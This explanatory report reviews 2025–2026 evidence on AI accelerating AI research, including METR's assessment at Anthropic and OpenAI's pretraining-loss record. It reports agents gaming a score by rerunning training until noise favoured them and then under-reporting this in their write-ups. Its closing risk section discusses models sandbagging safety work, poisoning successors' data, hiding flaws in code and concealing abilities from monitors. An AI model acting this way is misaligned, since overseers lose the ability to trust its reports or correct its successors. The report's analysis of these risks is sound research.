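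Claude could not speed up the training of Anthropic's own models by nearly that much. As Anthropic points out, the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Production code leaves much less. The comparison between models is more reliable because the test was the same for all of them. In less than a year, Claude went from somewhat below what a skilled person can do in a working day to far above it.

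People working with AI also benefit from better models on this kind of task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. METR randomly assigned them one of two models to work with. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

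Agents can make a lot of progress on such tasks without coming up with anything new. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents look for a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, for NanoGPT. The starting version reached the target in 3,290 training steps, and the best human version took 2,600. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up other people's solutions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models because they chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. But no model found a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones.

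Results were slightly different in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, which compared three models at reducing the time needed to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 made some novel changes, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow ones. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, much as Eurisko's rule H59 raised its own score by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

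In April 2026, Anthropic tried a harder problem, which was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. It also has a natural score, which is how much of the gap a method recovers between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

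Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings. They worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working full time put in about 80 hours a week, so the agents probably had around ten times as many hours. This makes the result less impressive as a test of skill, but the difference may not matter to a laboratory that can buy another 800 hours at that price.

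A more serious problem is that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. When agents test many ideas against one score, some may score well because they suit the particular models and data in the test. Research on training algorithms has a similar problem, because a change that helps a small model may help a large one much more or much less. An improvement matters for RSI only if it works on the next generation of models, so a high score in a small test is weak evidence that the self-improvement loop is getting stronger.

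In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked from a fairly underspecified prompt. This work came closer to recursive self-improvement because AI helped change a model's trained numbers, which the self-modifying agents could not change. But Luna was smaller than Sol, so Sol was not building a more capable successor. It is also hard to tell how much of the work Sol did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page account of the models doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

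### Research without a ready-made score

Anthropic described its supervision project as open-ended because the agents designed every experiment. Kirgis and colleagues classify it as a verifiable task because a program could calculate how well each method worked. Much AI research has no such program, and someone has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would answer the question, and when to give up and start again.

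Earlier attempts to test agents on this kind of work relied on peer review. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at a leading conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to generate a paper with a team of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper accepted by a new, experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors.

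Getting a paper accepted is a weak test of research ability. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore invented the "shadow evaluation". They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then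 reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at. Their first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, poorly designed tests and then presented the negative results as findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

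The agents also managed their time badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Neither spent half of its budget for running the model, though both judged that their papers weren't good enough. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance across many rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the research.

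The study is small, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that AI had written the papers. These problems are unlikely to explain such low scores, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all of the failures. It is less clear whether the results apply to frontier AI development, since Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of that work depends on open-ended research and how much is improving a known score.

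### When a score isn't enough

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows that agents' success depends on more than whether a program can score their work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a new post-training technique and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access, and a numerical score to improve.

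Sol's method achieved at most 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. Part of Sol's gain was outside the scope of the task, and its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for both. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying techniques it already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its repeats at all. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. Two studies aren't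 enough to explain the difference, but having a single number to maximise may have encouraged Fable 5 and Sol to cheat.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct it too, but gave up after several failed experiments. The models lacked original ideas and also struggled to make a good idea work.

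SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success and most human ideas for new training methods fail too. Nobody gave human researchers the same starting code and 3,000 hours of chip time, so we don't know how many would have found something comparable. The experiment does show that the two agents couldn't reliably produce a worthwhile new training method for a few thousand dollars.

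The quality of the feedback probably explains the difference between these results and the 52-fold speed-up better than the presence of a score does. When Claude speeds up a small training program, it gets quick, precise feedback on each change, and many small improvements add up. Testing a new post-training method takes an expensive training run, the result is noisy, and the method it has to beat already includes the easy improvements. In the shadow evaluations, agents first had to work out what would count as progress. Agents with less informative feedback depended more on judgement to choose experiments and interpret the results.

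### Is research judgement a lasting barrier?

Anthropic tried to measure this judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time, a difference of about 17 moments.

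The 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone astray. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models had the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. A model with these two success rates would beat the researcher half the time overall only if about two-thirds of the researcher's steps were wrong turns. The 20% may slightly understate the models' ability, since a suggestion that was only as good as a strong step presumably didn't count as better. The results suggest that Claude was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement, though they depend on Claude's own assessment of which suggestions were better.

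Anthropic has three reasons to think that a lack of judgement won't hold AI back for long. The first is that judgement matters less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes. But Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the gain. If they are right, a laboratory that automated all the small improvements could still need people for the important ideas.

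One of those two changes was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Researchers can find such a rule by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results, which is closer to what agents already do well. So the important ideas may not all need the same kind of judgement, although someone still had to realise that the old rule was worth questioning.

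The second reason is that AI could keep speeding up research even if it never acquired good judgement, because people would direct much more work than before. This is true up to a point, and the speed-up could easily be enough to pass the acceleration threshold. But Anthropic describes the result as "compounding acceleration", and by Amdahl's law the speed-up can't keep compounding unless the human share of the work keeps shrinking.

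Finally, Anthropic suggests that judgement may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The comparison isn't very strong, because a model can learn about jokes from a huge amount of text, while people rarely write down the research directions they rejected. It may also take months to find out whether a research direction was good. But Anthropic's test suggests that laboratories could use their records of many research sessions with known outcomes to train models to predict which steps turned out well.

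Kirgis and colleagues similarly suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. The shadow evaluations can't show whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. A model trained on such verdicts might also learn to write papers that the reviewer rates highly without doing better research.

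Some of the failures look like bad habits that training could correct, such as stopping with most of the budget unspent or submitting ten pages when the limit is nine. Getting an agent to recognise that a whole approach is mistaken and think of a better one may be much harder. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the main problem was poor judgement, a lack of creativity, or an inability to let go of a first idea.

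Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about AI's research ability. They cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. If some of the trends they extrapolate continue, AI would be completing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. But they acknowledge that GPT-6 fails some of the debugging tasks in OpenAI's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. The evidence about prediction also doesn't show that AI systems can think of good ideas, which is harder than predicting which of several will work.

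The sceptics accept that the barrier may be temporary. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team behind the shadow evaluations leaves open how quickly better training and scaffolds could overcome the agents' weaknesses. The team adds that other bottlenecks might then appear, such as limited compute or the need for real-world data. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about how soon agents will acquire research judgement, and how much faster AI would improve once they did.

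So far there is little evidence about the trend. Anthropic's test covers five months and mostly measures how well models do when people have made mistakes, and the shadow evaluations used models that developers have since replaced. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models and more papers. If the new agents still do the engineering well but get the same low scores for their research, that would be good evidence that judgement is improving more slowly than engineering skills.

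## Measuring the speed-up inside AI companies (2025–2026)

An agent that can't complete a research project alone may still speed up the people who direct it. METR tested this between February and June 2025 in a trial that let experienced open-source developers use AI tools on some of their tasks, chosen at random. AI slowed the developers down by about 20%, though they believed it had made them faster.

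METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the results. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI, and Becker and colleagues think these refusals probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. If half of all developers worked twice as fast with AI and the other half gained nothing, an experiment without the first half would find no benefit. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people are willing to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and some developers ran several agents at once, so their time on any one task was hard to measure.

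In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made them about 3 times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR had expected this gap because people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. On one version of the question, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

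March 2025 falls in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. Survey respondents estimated value, while the trial measured time, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they leave little reason to trust the exact size of the later estimates. METR found the answers broadly consistent with one another, which rules out careless respondents but not a shared tendency to overestimate.

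### Anthropic's figures for code and output

Anthropic's records from June 2026 cover people who work on frontier models. Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times as high as in 2024.

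The 80% figure is good evidence that AI has crossed the participation threshold in programming, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Compilers have long produced nearly all the machine code that computers run, but people still had to do the programming. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase measures quantity rather than quality and is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code, though a model may still use more lines than a person would.

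Code that passes tests isn't necessarily good enough to use. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic counts only code that it merged, which should exclude most code that passes tests but isn't good enough to use. Many of its staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by mid-2026.

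Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that eight times as much code implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, provided that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. As an illustration, suppose that research output is the square root of the product of coding and all other research work, so that the two matter equally. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives 2.8 times the output. If half of the new lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and the uplift falls to 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

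In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower but found the general picture plausible.

That restriction on the question matters because AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic probably would not have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes made its software more reliable but did not save four years of research time.

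METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way.

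### What does "four times as productive" mean?

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was unhappy that Anthropic had published the fourfold figure without explaining it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes several things that people could mean by uplift:

- **Serial speed-up.** AI helps as much as if everyone did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
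- **Parallel speed-up.** AI helps as much as if the company had four times as many similar employees. This is worth much less.
- **Speed-up of current work.** Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them cheap.

The share of the work that AI does also differs from how much it speeds people up. Greenblatt points out that AI could do 90% of the work without making people anywhere near ten times as fast.

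Greenblatt converts a serial speed-up into a pace of research by raising the speed-up to the power 0.55 and multiplying the result by experiment compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, a fourfold speed-up makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which don't speed up, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take a serial speed-up of about 5.3 times.

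Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would need an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40 if the observed figure was 4. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. A gap this large suggests that Anthropic and Greenblatt either had very different models of research or meant different things by uplift. Greenblatt guessed that the real serial speed-up was only about 1.55, which would speed up progress by less than a fifth under his formula. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, gave a similar figure of 1.6 for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

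### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The acceleration threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, which researchers can also measure directly. METR measured it at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

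The main public evidence is a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times |
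| 95% confidence interval for that calculation | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Results under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about the method. Other methods give a wider range of estimates, the lowest of which show hardly any acceleration.

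Part of the uncertainty is whether the increase was a single jump or a lasting change. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's previous trend, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but scored only about a point above the trend. Public models alone could therefore suggest a single jump with Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this reading was reasonable until METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, which also scored high. An earlier estimate of about 1.7 then rose to 1.9.

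But the jump may still account for some of the difference. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the scores quite well. The distinction affects forecasts because a jump would be a one-time gain for Anthropic, perhaps from building a larger model, whereas a steeper slope would add to the lead every month.

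METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), some estimates in informal staff polls were as high as 12 times, but METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

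METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though it thought factors unrelated to AI had probably helped in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it soon might. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

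Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. The published scores support the claim that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but readers mostly have to trust METR on the claim that AI is the main reason.

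There are reasons to trust it. METR took no payment, published the result of its main calculation under less favourable methods, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's contribution. But METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

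### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in November 2026, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't begin improving faster until late 2025, and their rate of improvement then rose by a similar amount. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

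Other data make this plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and tested how well they predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The explanation would also fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. If other companies had already sped up in 2024, the industry's earlier rate would have been higher than Anthropic's, so the measured acceleration would be smaller. METR itself suggested that the figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

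If a one-time change in training methods caused the speed-up, Anthropic's scores should follow a steeper line with a constant slope, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. One year of scores is too little to distinguish the two explanations. METR saw internal data on both reinforcement learning and pretraining and still thought AI was the main cause by October 2026. This counts against nostalgebraist's explanation, but the data that would show why METR thought so are redacted.

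METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but growth in the compute used for experiments is another possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became faster would buy more experiment compute to keep up with them. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's contribution to labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

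It is fair to credit AI with the acceleration from the extra compute too, if Anthropic would not have bought that compute without faster researchers. But the distinction between faster researchers and extra compute is important for the self-sustaining threshold, because new chips are an outside input and the loop would have to keep growing without them.

Higher benchmark scores may also overstate how much the models have improved. Developers can tune models to the kinds of question that benchmarks contain, and METR listed such overfitting as one reason its estimate could be too high. Anthropic's models also score so well on many of the benchmarks that little room remains to measure further gains. Even a perfect index of this kind would cover only well-specified tasks, and the shadow evaluations showed that an agent can excel at those and still produce research that reviewers reject.

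### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic's researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast, according to a three-step calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The first step separates research from training compute. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, their rate of improvement must more than double to double the overall rate. Greenblatt assumes that algorithms provide two-thirds of progress. If the normal overall rate is 1, algorithms contribute 2/3 and compute contributes 1/3. To reach an overall rate of 2, algorithms must contribute 5/3, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If they provide only half of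 normal progress, they must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Making research 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, a value between the two conflicting estimates that Whitfill and Wu got from the same data.

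Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, Anthropic could offset this by hiring more people and buying more compute. People still join at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at double speed. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months of this is perhaps 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

The table shows how sensitive the first two steps are to their assumptions. Each row after the first changes one of the first row's assumptions, and no row includes the allowance for easy ideas running out.

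| Assumption | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles because of AI; algorithms provide two-thirds of normal progress; labour and experiment compute are equally important | 6.3 |
| Algorithms provide only half of normal progress | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 70% and compute 30% | 3.7 |
| Labour has a weight of 30% and compute 70% | 21 |
| Labour replaces compute fairly easily (elasticity of 2) | 4.7 |
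| Labour replaces compute poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | No uplift is enough |
| Experiment compute grows in proportion to the uplift | 2.5 |
| AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration | 4.8 |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 2.6 |

Greenblatt considers both of the unequal weightings in the table somewhat plausible, but one gives an answer under 4 and the other an answer over 20. The row for poor substitution is a bigger problem for the argument, because there even unlimited labour can at most double the pace of research, which is less than the required 2.5 times. Something other than AI labour would then have to account for part of the acceleration.

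Cotra notes that the result fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about 12 times. This agreement is weak support because METR put little trust in those polls, and the calculation could equally have given 3 or 20. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 a few months earlier is hard to reconcile with an uplift of 10. Either AI became far more useful between spring and autumn, or the guess was too low, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

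Cotra compares a tenfold uplift, if it is real, to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

She also argues that faster research will produce better AI, which will speed up research again, so that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation goes well beyond the measurements. With constant outside effort, a loop in which each gain causes a further gain only half as large would also double the pace, but then stop accelerating. The extrapolation would be supported only if the pace kept rising after allowing for growth in compute, staff and other outside inputs.

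### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, going back to 2022. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI models can do comes from pretraining. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

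OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute.

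Benchmark tuning is a smaller worry here, since the test text is private and a model's loss doesn't depend on how it was trained to answer questions. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the set of test text is small and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which may have affected the comparison. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, which the post describes as doubtful but possible.

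OpenAI's recovery from a pretraining problem may also explain the sudden change. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of discoveries that people had made in the meantime, and then ran larger training runs on compute it already had. The timing of the change fits this account well. AI would then have caused little of the drop in loss, and the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up.

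The measure missed much of the progress made during its long flat stretch before 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses because OpenAI made most of its progress in between through post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning.

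A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't mean that AI overall is improving seven times as fast. General capability indexes show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as the reasoning they write before an answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, a model could be much better at predicting the next piece of text without being equally better at tasks that require thousands of pieces in a row.

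The loss record can't show who made the discoveries behind it. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining algorithms as early as 2027. That would be better evidence of a feedback loop than the drop in loss so far. OpenAI could test gw's explanation by publishing how much of the drop came from extra compute, from discoveries made before 2026, and from work in which AI played a large part.

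### The companies' interest in the story

Almost all of this data comes from companies that benefit when people believe their models are powerful. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The assessment appeared in the same month as the sale. A claim that Claude doubles the pace of its own development could make the shares more attractive.

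But Anthropic also had reasons to make the figure look small. Its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

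OpenAI's publication also had a drawback, because it gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree limits on development using loss as a common measure. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but warned that limits based on it would miss reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that such limits would give laboratories a reason to do more reinforcement learning.

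Because the companies' interests push the estimates in different directions, outsiders can't correct for them just by lowering every figure. They need the underlying data. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that METR saw but had to leave out.

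## Why the threshold is thought dangerous, and the limits companies have set (2023–2026)

If faster AI research only brought better products sooner, the evidence that Anthropic redacted would matter mostly to investors and competitors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives four reasons to think that recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be extremely dangerous:

- AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.
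- One misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could deliberately corrupt all its successors.
- Larger jumps between models could remove the chance to learn from failures while they are still small.
- The leading developer could get so far ahead that its rivals never catch up.

None of these dangers requires the loop to sustain itself. A misaligned model could corrupt its successor once it passes the participation threshold, where it does a substantial part of the work of building that successor. The other dangers grow as progress speeds up, whatever the cause.

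### Safety research that can't keep up

AI speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Agents do best when a program can quickly score each attempt, such as when they are making training code faster. Much safety research has no such score, because nobody can directly measure whether a model would deceive its developers if it had the chance. Governments and voters can speed up even less because, as Anthropic observes, more intelligence can't make an election happen before the date a constitution sets.

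The best reply is that capable, well-aligned AI would speed up safety research too. If capabilities and safety research both went ten times as fast, developers would have done as much safety research as before by the time they reached each level of capability, though lawmakers would have a tenth of the time. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models gives this argument some support. Its AI agents did far better than two human researchers, but the improvement did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

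The hope also depends on AI systems doing safety research as well as they do other research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz expects developers to catch a model that deliberately does poor safety research, at least over time. A model that does poor work because it lacks motivation would be harder to catch. Mowshowitz thinks models already do this to some extent, though probably not enough to be a serious problem yet. If models lacked motivation mainly for safety work, a laboratory that relied on them would make less progress on safety, relative to capabilities, than it had planned.

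### What successors inherit

Developers test every new model, but earlier models increasingly write its code, generate its training data and grade its answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, all of which Mowshowitz lists. In two of them, a model could directly affect later models, by hiding flaws in code to help misaligned ones or by poisoning the data that will train them. A model could also deliberately do poor safety research or undermine particular safety projects, which would make a bad successor harder to detect.

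Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as low. One of its main reasons is that its models seem bad at acting covertly. For example, they struggle to reason through a complicated plan without writing down their reasoning, which monitors can read. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this claim were wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less true. The evidence comes from tests, and a model good at concealment might recognise a test and hide its abilities.

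A model can also pass on a trait without any plan to do so. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), using data that had nothing to do with the trait. One of their experiments went like this:

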